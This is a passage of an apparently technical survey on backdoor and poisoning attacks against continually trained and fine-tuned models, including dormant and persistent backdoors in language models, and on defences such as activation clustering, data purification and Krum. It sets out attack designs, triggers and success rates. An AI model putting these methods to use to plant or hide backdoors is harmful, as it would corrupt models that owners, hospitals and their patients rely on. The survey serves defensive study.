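| Learning method | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| EWC | 86% | 82% | 90% |
| XdG | 86% | 78% | 82% |
| LwF | 88% | 83% | 90% |
| DGR | 64% | 63% | 89% |
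| A-GEM | 91% | 88% | 93% |

The researchers repeated the test with a smaller network and with two sets of tasks based on handwritten digits, for 36 combinations in all. Attack success ranged from 82% to 95%. When they used random neurons instead of important ones, the backdoor began to fail as early as the second task. In tests with EWC and A-GEM on the digits, attack success stayed between 81% and 99% whichever task the attacker controlled, so the attacker did not need to go first.

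Guo and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal. It averages about four percentage points across the 36 combinations, which an owner might not notice. In the brain-scan trial of repeated passes, honest training alone caused scores to vary by about that much. But on a simple digit task, the smaller network's accuracy with EWC fell from 100% to 91%, and an owner with a modest set of held-out digits would have noticed the problem.

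The trigger can also be a physical object or a piece of text, rather than a square added to a digital image. Guo and colleagues photographed objects with an orange ball nearby, and the ball caused the wrong answer in 86% of cases with LwF and 82% with DGR. They also attacked a network that sorts newsgroup posts by subject. Adding the name of the baseball player Ray Lankford to a hockey post made the network classify it as baseball. The text attack's success rate averaged 93.4% over ten tasks and was 85% after the last one.

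#### Defences and limits

The researchers then tested the attack against two published defences. SentiNet looks for a region of an image that determines the model's answer even when pasted onto other images. I-BAU searches for small input changes that would trigger a backdoor, and adjusts the model to resist them. Without a defence, the model's clean accuracy was 83% and the attack success rate was 90%. With SentiNet these figures were 81% and 89.5%, and with I-BAU they were 79% and 88%. I-BAU therefore reduced clean accuracy by 4 percentage points and attack success by only 2.

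This was a demanding test for the defences because the researchers had adapted the attack to each one. They give no figures for the unadapted attack, and they tested only LwF on CIFAR-10. The results show that an attacker who knows the owner's defence can prepare for it, but they do not show that every persistent backdoor would get past the defences.

It is also unclear how well the mechanism would work in a hospital network. The experiments used small images and small networks, with known boundaries between tasks. Most tasks involved different categories, which may be why they used different neurons. If hospitals train a model for the same diagnosis, their tasks would probably use many of the same neurons, and later training might then disturb a backdoor more than it did in the experiments.

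One of the digit datasets comes closer to that situation, because each of its ten tasks has the same ten possible answers. The attack still succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. But the tasks in that dataset differ in how the pixels of the images are rearranged, which makes them much less alike than brain scans from two hospitals. These figures therefore don't settle whether the attack would work in the hospital case.

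### A backdoor that appears when the owner adds categories

In *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor that has little visible effect until the owner extends the returned model to recognise more things.

An image classifier scores each category and chooses the highest. Jiang and colleagues trained a model so that the trigger lowers every existing category's score by roughly the same amount. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for bird. If the trigger subtracts 15 from each, the scores become −6, −11 and −13, and the model still labels it a cat. The owner then trains the model to recognise ships as well. The trigger does not lower the ship score, so even a low score of 1 exceeds −6, and the model labels the cat as a ship.

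The attacker doesn't need to know which categories the owner will add, but it cannot choose among them if there are several. Jiang and colleagues counted any wrong answer to a triggered image as a success.

The experiments tested the attack on everyday photographs, house numbers and traffic signs, with two ways of adding categories. In one, the owner had kept only a sample of the old data and used a method that limits forgetting. In the other, the owner retrained the entire network on all the old and new data. The simpler version of the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time when the owner had only a sample of the old data, but only 78% to 80% of the time on photographs and house numbers when the owner retrained on all the data. A stronger version, which concentrates the effect in one neuron, succeeded at least 95% of the time in every test. Random patterns in place of the trigger caused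 errors less than 7% of the time.

This is a severe test of whether later honest training removes tampering, since an owner can hardly do more than train on the complete old and new data. But the hidden behaviour was already partly active before anyone added categories. At that stage, an untampered model was 92% accurate on traffic signs with the trigger. The simpler attack lowered this to 73%, and the one-neuron version to 82%. An owner who happened to test the right trigger could have noticed the drop.

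On inputs without the trigger, the tampered model's accuracy before the extension was within two percentage points of an untampered model's. Detection is also harder because methods such as Neural Cleanse search for triggers that lead to each existing category, and the attacker's target category does not exist yet. An owner who tests a returned model on arrival should therefore test it again after adding categories, even if the owner did all the training in between.

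### Backdoors that fine-tuning strengthens

An owner's ordinary fine-tuning can activate a backdoor, as can adding categories. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker in *Dormant Backdoor* who publishes a model and expects others to fine-tune it on data the attacker has never seen.

The attacker simulates that fine-tuning on a public dataset, then looks for starting weights that meet three conditions: the trigger works after the simulated training, the model remains accurate on ordinary images, and its outputs before fine-tuning closely match those of a clean model. The attacker assumes that fine-tuning on different data will change the weights similarly enough for the same preparation to work.

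The researchers prepared the backdoor in CLIP, a model that links images with text, using the large ImageNet photograph collection. They then fine-tuned the model on five other datasets. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary BadNets backdoor.

| Fine-tuning data | BadNets success before | BadNets success after | Dormant Backdoor success before | Dormant Backdoor success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
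| Common objects (Caltech101) | 91.2% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Flowers | 99.5% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Food | 99.8% | 40.2% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| Pets | 99.4% | 57.0% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 97.9% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

The BadNets results show that fine-tuning is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, even when the attacker hasn't prepared for it. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoor on common objects but left it working on nearly two-thirds of triggered scenes. Against the attacker who had prepared for fine-tuning, it left the owner far worse off than leaving the model alone would have.

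Most of these tests used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) instead of the full model. In a separate test on common objects, the backdoor also survived training all the weights, with attack success at 96.5%, compared with 99.5% after LoRA. Attack success after the four other forms of fine-tuning, including LoRA, was between 94% and 99.5%. The recipients had only 16 training images per category. A hospital with thousands of scans might change the model more, although increasing the training from 20 to 50 epochs barely affected the result.

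Many earlier versions of this idea required more of the attacker. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one, Latent Backdoor, that relies on the recipient keeping the network's early layers frozen. Li and colleagues point out that others need data closely resembling the recipient's. A contributor in a medical project may well have such data, since it trains for the same diagnosis as the owner.

Similar attacks work on language models. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model, then makes the model insert advertisements, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. The attacker did not need to know the user's data or settings, but the attack succeeded considerably less often when the user's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour.

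The choice of fine-tuning data can affect an attack in ways that neither the attacker nor the owner planned. *All-in-One* (2026) reports an attack on the language model Llama-3.1-8B that was not aimed at fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the tampered model on general text from Wikipedia, the attack success rate reached 93% within 100 training steps. When they trained it on programming instructions instead, success peaked at 14% and returned to zero by step 400. The researchers leave open which kinds of data reliably activate the attack. An owner with a suspicious model therefore has no basis for choosing a safe dataset, and testing the model after fine-tuning on one dataset gives little information about how it would behave after fine-tuning on another.

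### Why protection against forgetting can protect the backdoor

A backdoor that is already active can also benefit from the owner's training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to create one that honest training would maintain. In their experiments, the user fine-tunes a language model on correct examples of the task the attacker targeted, then on tasks from other fields. Over several rounds, the new attack, P-Trojan, kept more than 99% of its effectiveness, while older backdoors lost 50% to 70%.

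It relies on gradients, which show how a change in the model would affect the training error. Let $g_b$ be the gradient for the backdoor task and $g_c$ the gradient for the honest version of the same task. Their similarity is

$$s = \frac{g_b \cdot g_c}{\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two tasks pull the model in the same direction, and −1 means they pull it in opposite directions. The attacker searches for a trigger that makes $s$ large. In a film-review classification test, an ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and honest fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 100% to 70%. The optimised trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

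Cui and colleagues also derive an upper limit for the error on the backdoor task after honest training:

$$L_b^{\text{after}} \le L_b^{\text{before}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\,G\,s$$

where $\Delta$ limits the total change in the weights, $G$ limits the size of the gradients, and $\beta$ and $\upsilon$ are positive constants. A low error means that the backdoor still works. Greater similarity lowers the limit, while the term in $\Delta^2$ raises it as the training moves the model further. The result assumes that the honest training does not make the model worse at the task the attacker targeted. It also gives only a ceiling, so it can guarantee that some backdoors survive but cannot guarantee that training will remove any.

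That assumption is a problem for the owner because it describes what the owner wants from further training. Cui and colleagues found that replaying old examples or freezing part of the network also helped the backdoor persist, as long as the model remained good at the targeted task. An owner who tries to preserve everything the returned model can do may therefore preserve the backdoor too. Deliberately letting the model forget risks losing the contributor's useful work along with the backdoor. Reverting to the version the owner sent out removes the tampering but also discards the whole contribution.

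## Attack experiments in which the contributor controls only the training data

If the owner can make the contributor run the agreed training code and return exactly the weights it produces, the contributor can no longer change the loss function, enlarge its update or choose which neurons will hold a backdoor. It still chooses the data, which the owner cannot inspect. If it runs the agreed code on poisoned data, re-running the training would only confirm that it trained as declared.

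An owner who collects data from outside suppliers and trains the model in-house also faces an attacker who controls only the training data. Most experiments on poisoning in continual learning simulate this arrangement, but they also apply when a contributor trains the model and the owner can enforce the training procedure.

### Noise that makes a model forget

In *BrainWash*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023) designed training images that make a network forget its earlier tasks. The attacker needs the network's current weights and the data for the next task, but doesn't need the earlier data or knowledge of the method the learner uses to limit forgetting. A contributor already has the weights and the data for the next task.

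The attacker first uses the weights to reconstruct stand-ins for the earlier data, a technique called model inversion. The size of the output layer shows how many categories there are. The attacker chooses an earlier category and adjusts the pixels of an artificial image until the network confidently assigns the image to that category. Many meaningless images would also be classified this way, so the attacker penalises unnatural differences between neighbouring pixels. Many networks also store statistics about the earlier data during training, and the attacker tries to match these.

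The attacker then adds noise to the new task's images. It has to predict how the network will change when it trains on them, so the problem has two levels. The inner level represents the training:

$$\tilde{\theta}(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is a new image with label $y_i$, $\delta_i$ is the noise added to it, and $L$ is the network's error. $\tilde{\theta}(\delta)$ is the set of weights that comes out of training on the noisy images. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the noise that makes those weights perform as badly as possible on the reconstructed images $\hat{x}_j$ with labels $\hat{y}_j$:

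$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_j L(\hat{x}_j,\, \hat{y}_j;\, \tilde{\theta}(\delta)) \quad \text{with every pixel changed by less than } \varepsilon$$

This is the "reckless" version, which ignores how well the network learns the new task. The "cautious" version subtracts a penalty for errors on clean images of the new task:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_j L(\hat{x}_j,\, \hat{y}_j;\, \tilde{\theta}(\delta)) \;-\; \eta \sum_i L(x_i,\, y_i;\, \tilde{\theta}(\delta))$$

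A larger $\eta$ makes the attacker give more weight to preserving accuracy on the new task.

An exact solution would require tracing how every pixel affects the model through the whole training run. Abbasi and colleagues instead simulate one training step at a time. They use ordinary fine-tuning in the simulation because their attacker doesn't know the learner's method. A contributor who has agreed on a training method with the owner could simulate the training more accurately.

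#### Accuracy losses

The researchers tested the attack on five methods that penalise changes to important weights: Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), Riemannian Walk (RWALK), AFEC and ANCL. They used three collections of photographs, dividing CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet into ten tasks each and tinyImageNet into 20. They poisoned the last task and measured

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(A_{i,i} - A_{T,i}\right)$$

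where $T$ is the number of tasks, $A_{i,i}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ just after the network learned it, and $A_{T,i}$ is the accuracy on the same task at the end.

The table shows results averaged over the five methods, with noise of up to 30% of the brightness range. Each cell shows forgetting in percentage points, followed by accuracy on the new task.

| Dataset | Clean data | Random noise | Cautious attack | Reckless attack |
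|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.2 / 69.6% | 13.1 / 58.9% | 22.1 / 48.5% | 24.7 / 41.0% |
| miniImageNet | 3.9 / 61.1% | 15.7 / 48.3% | 26.3 / 30.6% | 30.5 / 19.2% |
| tinyImageNet | 3.7 / 55.6% | 12.4 / 39.7% | 24.9 / 25.6% | 26.2 / 20.4% |

Random noise of the same strength usually caused roughly half as much forgetting as the designed noise, so a contributor can do considerable damage without solving an optimisation problem. With RWALK on CIFAR-100, random noise caused more forgetting than the designed noise of the reckless attack (25.5 points against 21.6).

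Withholding the old data from the contributor gives the owner little protection. In a separate test with EWC on CIFAR-100, forgetting was 28 to 29 points whether the attacker used reconstructed images or the real earlier data, compared with 5.2 points after training on clean data. A stronger penalty on changing important weights weakened the attack slightly but also lowered the model's overall performance.

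The cautious version matters to anyone who can test only the new task. In institutional incremental learning (IIL), the next hospital to train the model has none of the earlier hospitals' cases. If the model performs acceptably on the new kind of case, that hospital has no direct sign that the model has forgotten the others. With weaker noise (up to 10% of the brightness range), the cautious attack on CIFAR-100 raised average forgetting from 3.2 to 8.1 points and lowered new-task accuracy from 69.6% with clean data to 59.0%. Someone who knew what accuracy to expect would notice the ten-point shortfall, but a new task may have no earlier score for comparison.

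The original owner can test the returned model on its old cases and would see a 20-point loss immediately. A contributor could add less noise so that the loss looks like ordinary forgetting, but the attack would then do less harm.

### Blurred images and no access to the weights

Pawlak and colleagues tested a much weaker attacker, who sees only one task's data and has no access to the model. This attacker only applies a standard corruption, such as Gaussian blur, and can apply it to every image or to just half of the categories as "bait". If the dogs are blurred and the cats are sharp, the network can tell them apart by sharpness without learning what either looks like.

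The learner adds new categories to a single list and stores no old examples. In one test, the researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks and poisoned the third. The learner used Learning without Forgetting (LwF). The table shows accuracy after all five tasks.

| Training data for task 3 | Earlier categories | Later categories | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.3% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| All images blurred | 59.1% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
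| Half the categories blurred | 43.8% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The blurred images hurt the network's performance on categories whose images the attacker had not altered, including some that the network learned later from clean data. When the researchers trained a network on all the categories together, the same blur barely affected the other categories. The damage spreads because the network trains on one contributor's data at a time, as it does in serial sharing.

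Blurring 80% of the images in half the categories did much less damage than blurring all of them. This would seriously hinder an attacker who supplies only a small part of a large dataset, but not a contributor who controls every image in its own turn. Poisoning the first task did the most harm, but the owner has usually completed that task before sharing the model.

LwF protects against forgetting by keeping the model close to its earlier predictions. When Pawlak and colleagues strengthened this constraint, the bait's damage to earlier categories rose from 3.1 to 7.1 percentage points, while its damage to later ones fell from 12.6 to 7.4. An owner who cares most about the original task could therefore suffer more damage from the attack under the stronger setting, although the model's clean accuracy on that task also improves.

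The contributor's own test scores would not expose the attack. The model learns to recognise blurred images, so it scores reasonably well if the contributor tests it on blurred data held out from training. It does much worse on clean images, which the owner may not have for the new categories.

### Backdoors in a small share of the data

A contributor can also plant a backdoor through the data alone. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* describes experiments with such backdoors and names IIL as a workflow at risk. The attacker can change up to 5% of one task's data but has no access to the weights or the training code. The attacker stamps a small checkerboard on some images and labels them all as the first category of its own task.

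The researchers tested 11 learning methods in task-, domain- and class-incremental settings, though not every method in every setting. Most tests used ten versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They measured how much accuracy fell on images containing the trigger, and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack.

The attack required very little poisoned data. With EWC, poisoning 0.1% of the first task, or about 60 images, reduced average accuracy on triggered images across all ten tasks to 14.48%, about 80 percentage points below that of an untampered model.

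The backdoor spread more easily to later tasks than to earlier ones. With Deep Generative Replay, which trains on artificial copies of old examples, poisoning the first task reduced accuracy on inputs containing the trigger to nearly zero on all later tasks. Poisoning the last task reduced it by only about 30% on earlier tasks. In a related test, the part of the network that generates the artificial examples also learned the trigger. After the attackers poisoned images of 0 and 1, it produced artificial 2s and 3s that also had the checkerboard, and the network then trained on them.

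Under single-pass IIL, an attacker that trains early therefore has an advantage that partly offsets the risk that later training will weaken its backdoor. With repeated passes (CIIL), every other institution eventually trains after the attacker, so the attacker's place in the order matters less.

Several dishonest contributors can also share the work. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data in tasks 2, 5 and 8, giving each task a different piece of the checkerboard. The complete pattern still triggered wrong answers at test time. They calculate that if each of ten tasks has a 30% chance of being poisoned, the chance that at least one is poisoned is

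$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{10} \approx 97\%$$

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and the researchers chose 30% for the experiment. With a 1% risk per task, the answer would be about 10%.

The results were weaker on colour photographs. The researchers suspect that the network forgot the backdoor along with everything else, because the learning methods performed poorly on that data. If so, better methods for limiting forgetting could also make data-only backdoors last longer. The tests on photographs don't establish this, since the methods differ in other ways besides how much they forget.

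#### Correctly labelled images and a frozen network

An auditor who looked through the poisoned digits would find wrong labels. *Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) avoids this by leaving every label correct. It targets prompt-based continual learning, which keeps a large pretrained image network fixed and trains a classifier and a pool of prompts. Prompts are short lists of numbers that the network processes along with the image. Most of these methods choose the prompts that best match each image.

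The large network doesn't change, so it forgets less and nobody has to store old examples, which makes the approach attractive to suppliers who cannot share data. In the experiments, the attacker supplies one category and may alter at most 25 of its images. The attacker does not know the model, the training procedure or the other suppliers' data.

The attacker trains a substitute model on public photographs and searches for a faint pattern that makes the model choose the target category. It then repeatedly trains the substitute on more data and readjusts the pattern so that it keeps working as the prompts change. Finally, the attacker adds the pattern to some of its own images that already belong to the target category. At test time, the pattern is three times stronger and can appear on any image.

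The researchers tested six prompt-based methods on a collection of 200 categories. The attack succeeded 94.7% to 99.8% of the time when the categories were split into five or ten tasks, and 71.3% to 98.8% of the time when they were split into 20. Clean accuracy never fell by more than about one percentage point. The attack succeeded least often against CODA-Prompt, which blends all the prompts for every image, so clean prompts still influence the answer.

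Repeatedly readjusting the pattern appears to make the attack more successful. On a bird-recognition test with the L2P method, the full attack succeeded 99.96% of the time, compared with about 13.5% for an earlier attack without the readjustment. The earlier attack also used a different error formula, so the readjustment may not explain the whole gap.

Changing the formula solved another problem for the attacker. Some patterns also fool an untampered network, so the poisoned training isn't responsible for the wrong answers. The pattern made with the usual formula fooled clean models between 34% and 97% of the time, and the new formula reduced this to zero. The second pattern is a true backdoor because it depends on what the model learned from the attacker's images.

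An owner using this method could compare the fixed network with its own copy and confirm that no weight had changed. The check would not reveal the backdoor, because the attack works through the prompts and the classifier, which are supposed to change.

### Control over which old examples the model sees

Someone who controls which stored examples a model replays during training can weaken its protection against forgetting without altering any images. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies an insider who chooses the stored examples for each training batch. The insider can read the examples' labels and logs of the model's recent errors on them, but cannot access the weights or change the data.

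An auditor checks that the number of replayed examples stays fixed and that the mix of categories remains close to the mix in storage. The attacker solves

$$\max_p \sum_c u_c\,p_c \quad \text{such that} \quad D(p, p_0) \le \delta$$

where $p_c$ is category $c$'s share of the replay, $p_0$ is the normal mix, and $D$ measures the difference between the two. $\delta$ is the largest difference the audit allows. The score $u_c$ estimates how much harm the attacker can do by replaying more of category $c$, and in the experiments it comes from recent errors.

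Suppose four categories each normally supply 25% of the replay. If the audit measures the total share moved between categories and allows $\delta = 0.1$, the attacker can raise one category to 35% and cut another to 15%, so the second gets much less rehearsal. The attacker can also choose which examples to use within a category, which a check on category shares would not detect.

Sharshar and colleagues tested two ways of measuring the difference, with four replay methods on four image datasets. The version of the attack that was harder to detect removed 36% to 53% of the model's final accuracy. For example, the accuracy of a plain replay learner fell from 50.4% to 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 32.5% on CORe50. The other version often did slightly more damage but exceeded the researchers' warning levels more frequently.

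The cause of the damage is unclear. The attack is supposed to change the category mix by the full amount allowed, yet in many runs 95% of batches used no more than about 5% of that allowance. Such small changes seem unlikely to halve accuracy on their own. The choice of examples within each category may account for part of the loss.

This attacker controls part of the training procedure as well as the data, so it falls outside the strictest form of enforcement. An owner can remove that control by fixing the selection rule and the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. Sharshar and colleagues list tampering with the seed as one possible way to carry out the attack. If the agreed code lets the contributor choose the seed, the owner hasn't fully specified the training.

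In most handovers the contributor has no stored examples from the owner. A workflow like the sepsis trial, which passed stored representations between hospitals, would create the opportunity for an attack that relies on stored data.

### Defences that inspect the data

Someone with the training images could easily find the checkerboard backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* tests a defense called activation clustering. For each predicted category, the defender records the activity each image produces in a late layer of the network, then splits the images into two groups by similarity of activity. An image classified as "0" because of a checkerboard should produce different activity from an ordinary 0.

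In one test, 3,000 of the last task's images were poisoned. The method flagged 3,021 images as suspicious, including 2,896 of the poisoned ones, or 96.5%. The defender can then correct the labels and retrain the model. But the test covered only one learner at a 5% poisoning rate, far above the 0.1% that had been enough for the attack. The method also looks for a group of about the size the poisoning rate would produce, and a real defender would not know that rate.

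Pawlak and colleagues' rollback defence depends on recognising a poisoned task. It runs the task's images through the network before and after training, measures how much the response has changed, and adds up the changes layer by layer. This running total tends to rise more steeply for poisoned tasks. The defender sets a threshold by training on a task known to be clean, and rejects any later task that exceeds it.

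With the simplest threshold, the test detected 80% of attacks that blurred every image and 60% of those that blurred half the categories. In the half-category experiment, it also wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. A stricter threshold raised detection of the half-category attacks to 80% but rejected 20% of clean tasks, which would be a serious loss if each rejection discarded an honest hospital's work.

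The paper reports that 8% of the test tasks were poisoned, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with a share of about 31%. The detection rates still hold, but a larger share of alarms would be false where attacks are rarer. If 8 of 100 tasks used half-blurred data, the simplest threshold would catch about five of the eight and raise about two false alarms.

Stored examples of the old data protected the model better. With 2,000 of them mixed into the training data, final accuracy on earlier CIFAR-10 categories was 73.8% under the half-blurred attack and 73.9% without an attack. Pawlak and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that stored examples are clean. An owner who trains the returned model further on its own data is better placed, because it can vouch for the examples it collected. Such training could restore forgotten abilities, but the experiments with persistent backdoors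 give no reason to expect it to remove backdoors.

#### Purification during training

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these defences, which removes suspicious images before the model learns from them. The method uses a fixed pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called its features, then splits each category's images into two groups by feature similarity. Images that share a trigger should form a tight group, so the method usually keeps the more varied group and sets the tighter one aside.

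Some of the rejected images are harmless. The method trains a small added network on the accepted images, uses the model to guess new labels for the rejected ones, and readmits those that fit the guessed category well enough. Each task gets its own added network, which then stays fixed.

The researchers poisoned 5% of each task's training data with three attacks, including the latent task backdoor, and tested the defence on three photograph datasets. With the defence, attack success rates ranged from 0.07% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy was at least 90.9%. Each figure comes from one training run. In a smaller test with three runs, the defence reduced average attack success from 27.5% to 0.08%.

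The comparison with other methods is less convincing. Lin and colleagues gave their own method five preparatory passes through the data and one final pass, but gave the other methods one pass. ER-ACE, an ordinary replay method, also kept a basic backdoor's success rate to 0.84% on CIFAR-100 without any special defence. The value of readmitting images is unclear too. It raised clean accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7% in one series of tests, but in another, accuracy was slightly higher without it.

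All three attacks changed the labels of the poisoned images. The main tests did not include an attack like Nguyen and colleagues', with at most 25 correctly labelled images, and they used only one poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee. It depends on how accurately the method can estimate the average features of the clean images and of the poisoned ones. For each group, the error is at most

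$$e = \sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\ln\frac{2}{\rho}}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how widely the group's features spread, $m$ is the number of images in it, and $\rho$ is the permitted chance of failure. The guarantee holds only if the distance between the two averages is more than twice the sum of the two errors. If the attacker cuts its share of a task from 5% to 0.1%, $m$ for the poisoned group falls by a factor of 50 and that group's error becomes about seven times larger. The guarantee is therefore hardest to meet for the smallest attacks, and it also assumes that poisoned images have clearly different features, which a careful attacker would try to prevent.

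#### Who can run each defence

Each method that looks for poison needs the contributor's images, and the contributor is the party the owner is trying to check.

| Defence | What it needs | Who can run it in a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | The training images and the trained model | The contributor, or an auditor with access to its data |
| Detecting a poisoned task | The task's images and the weights before and after training | The contributor or an auditor; the owner can restore the old weights |
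| Purification | The images before and during training | The contributor, or whoever does the training |
| Mixing in clean old examples | Trusted old data during training | The owner if it trains last; the contributor only if the owner shares the examples |

An owner who can enforce the training code could include a filter that purifies the training data. The contributor would then have to design poison that passes the filter, but could privately test candidates against it as many times as it liked. If the owner cannot enforce the code, a dishonest contributor can skip the filter and claim that it ran.

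The filters are more useful when the contributor is honest but someone else has poisoned its data, because the contributor then has its own reasons to run the defence properly. For example, a hospital may receive poisoned images from outside clinics, or a company may collect them from the internet.

### Differences from a real handover

Most of these experiments give the attacker less access or control than a contributor would have. Of the attacks that alter images, only *BrainWash* uses the model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker has to train a substitute on public photographs, while a contributor could design its trigger using the actual model. The backdoor experiments also limit poisoning to a small part of one task. That limit suits a supplier whose data is mixed with everyone else's, but a serial contributor provides all the data for its turn. Pawlak and colleagues point out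 that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, so they may not work against such a contributor.

The owner is also in a stronger position than the learners in the forgetting experiments, because those learners had discarded their earlier data and an owner normally still has theirs. Testing the returned model on old cases would expose the larger losses in *BrainWash* and the half-blurred experiments.

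The tasks in these experiments differ from those in medical collaboration. *BrainWash* gives each task its own output layer, and the blurring and prompt experiments add new categories with each task. Hospitals training a model for one diagnosis share the same output layer and categories. Forgetting is milder in that setting, which might make a forgetting attack less effective or its damage easier to notice.

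## What theory says about poisoning and its detection

Theorists try to establish what any attack or defence of a given kind can achieve, whereas an experiment shows what one attack did to one set of models. Theorems require assumptions about the model, the attacker and the other contributors. How much a theorem helps an owner depends mostly on whether those assumptions hold when the owner hands over a model for further training.

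### Poisoned tasks in continual learning

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan study a learner that trains on $T$ tasks in turn and cannot go back to old data. For task $t$ it chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$L_t(w) + \frac{1}{2}\,(w - w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w - w_{t-1})$$

The first part, $L_t(w)$, is the average error on the task's examples. The second part, the regularisation, penalises distance from the previous weights $w_{t-1}$, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. The penalties against forgetting described earlier have this form.

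The attacker poisons $K$ of the tasks. For each one, a budget $M$ limits the expected sum of the squared changes to the task's data. The attacker can use this budget to shift the mean of the data or raise its variance. Suppose a model estimates tumour volume and the attacker alters the recorded volumes. Adding 2 ml to every record shifts the mean. Adding or subtracting 2 ml at random raises the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. Both use the same amount of the budget, because every squared change is 4.

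Hu and Duan ask whether the model's expected error still approaches the minimum as the number of tasks grows. They call a budget bounded if it grows more slowly than $T$.

| Tasks poisoned | Budget per task | Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Shifted mean | Regularisation cannot guarantee convergence |
| A constant share | Unbounded | Either kind | Regularisation cannot guarantee convergence |
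| A fixed number | Unbounded | Either kind | Converges if the learner discards suspicious tasks |
| A constant share | Bounded | Higher variance only | Converges, and faster with a tailored penalty |

A model with a single weight is enough to prove the failures. Each task supplies one noisy measurement of the true value $w^*$, and the attacker adds $\Delta$ to it. The learner keeps a share $c$ of its old weight and takes the rest from the new measurement, so a stronger penalty means a larger $c$. If $c$ stays the same and the attacker poisons every task, the expected weight is

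$$\mathbb{E}[w_T] = w^* + \Delta + c^{\,T}(w_0 - w^* - \Delta)$$

Let the true value be 10, the starting weight 0 and the shift 2. With $c = 0.9$, the expected weight after 50 tasks is 11.9, close to the attacker's target of 12. With $c = 0.999$ it is only 0.6, because the penalty limits learning from the honest part of the data as well as from the shift. Tuning the penalty so that the weight stops at 10 would require knowing the shift, and the same penalty would leave the weight below 10 if nobody attacked.

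An owner usually starts in a better position than the learner in the theorem. If the owner's weight is already 10, fifty poisoned tasks move it by only 0.1 with $c = 0.999$, but by almost 2 with $c = 0.9$. Strong regularisation can therefore protect what the model has already learned, but the model will then learn very little from anyone. An owner with trusted test cases could also notice the drift, which the learner in the theorem cannot do.

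Added variance does less harm because random errors average out. Averaging over $T$ tasks divides their variance by at most $T$, so the damage disappears if $M$ grows more slowly than $T$ and persists if $M$ grows as fast as $T$. The tailored penalty makes the model less sensitive to the features an attacker would gain most by corrupting.

When only a few tasks are poisoned, the learner can try to find them. A large update doesn't reliably indicate poisoning, because an honest task that corrects earlier poisoning also changes the weights a lot. Hu and Duan combine the last two updates into a score in which the influence of all earlier tasks cancels out. If the score is too high, the learner discards both tasks and restores the weights from before them. The final error is then at most proportional to $K^2/(\epsilon T)$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks, $T$ is the total number of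 tasks, and $\epsilon$ is the accepted chance of flagging any honest task. This limit is reassuring for a hundred updates with two poisoned ones, but much less so for a chain of five hospitals.

The owner also couldn't compute the score from the returned weights alone. The score depends on the curvature of each task's error (how fast the error's slope changes as the weights move), which only someone with that task's data can measure. A dishonest contributor could report false values.

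The theory's convergence guarantees apply to linear regression, not deep networks, and assume that every task has the same true weights and that the attacker alters only the answers. The result on faster convergence also requires, among other conditions, that the tasks' data vary along the same directions. Hu and Duan argue that the linear case is informative because very large networks can behave almost linearly during training, and because many systems now train only a linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained network. The argument is more convincing for those systems than for a hospital network in which every layer changes.

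They tested both types on photographs, using 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned. The score detected every attack, even on the pretrained network, whose accuracy barely changed. They also tested iCaRL, a method the theory doesn't cover. It mixes stored clean examples into training, and it withstood the shifted attacks better than a standard penalty did. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out defences that use trusted old data. The theory also doesn't cover backdoors, because it measures overall error, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

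### Krum and the need for enough honest contributors

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average in federated learning with a rule that limits what a dishonest minority can do. One of the best-known rules is Krum, from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). In this field, a "Byzantine" party is one that may send anything.

Suppose $n$ parties send updates and at most $f$ of them are malicious. For each update, the server finds the $n-f-2$ closest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. It adopts only the update with the lowest total.

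Krum requires $n \ge 2f+3$ so that every update's score includes its distance to at least one honest update. Up to $f$ of an update's $n-f-2$ neighbours may be malicious, which leaves at least $n-2f-2 \ge 1$ honest ones. A malicious update therefore cannot get a low score merely by being close to other malicious updates.

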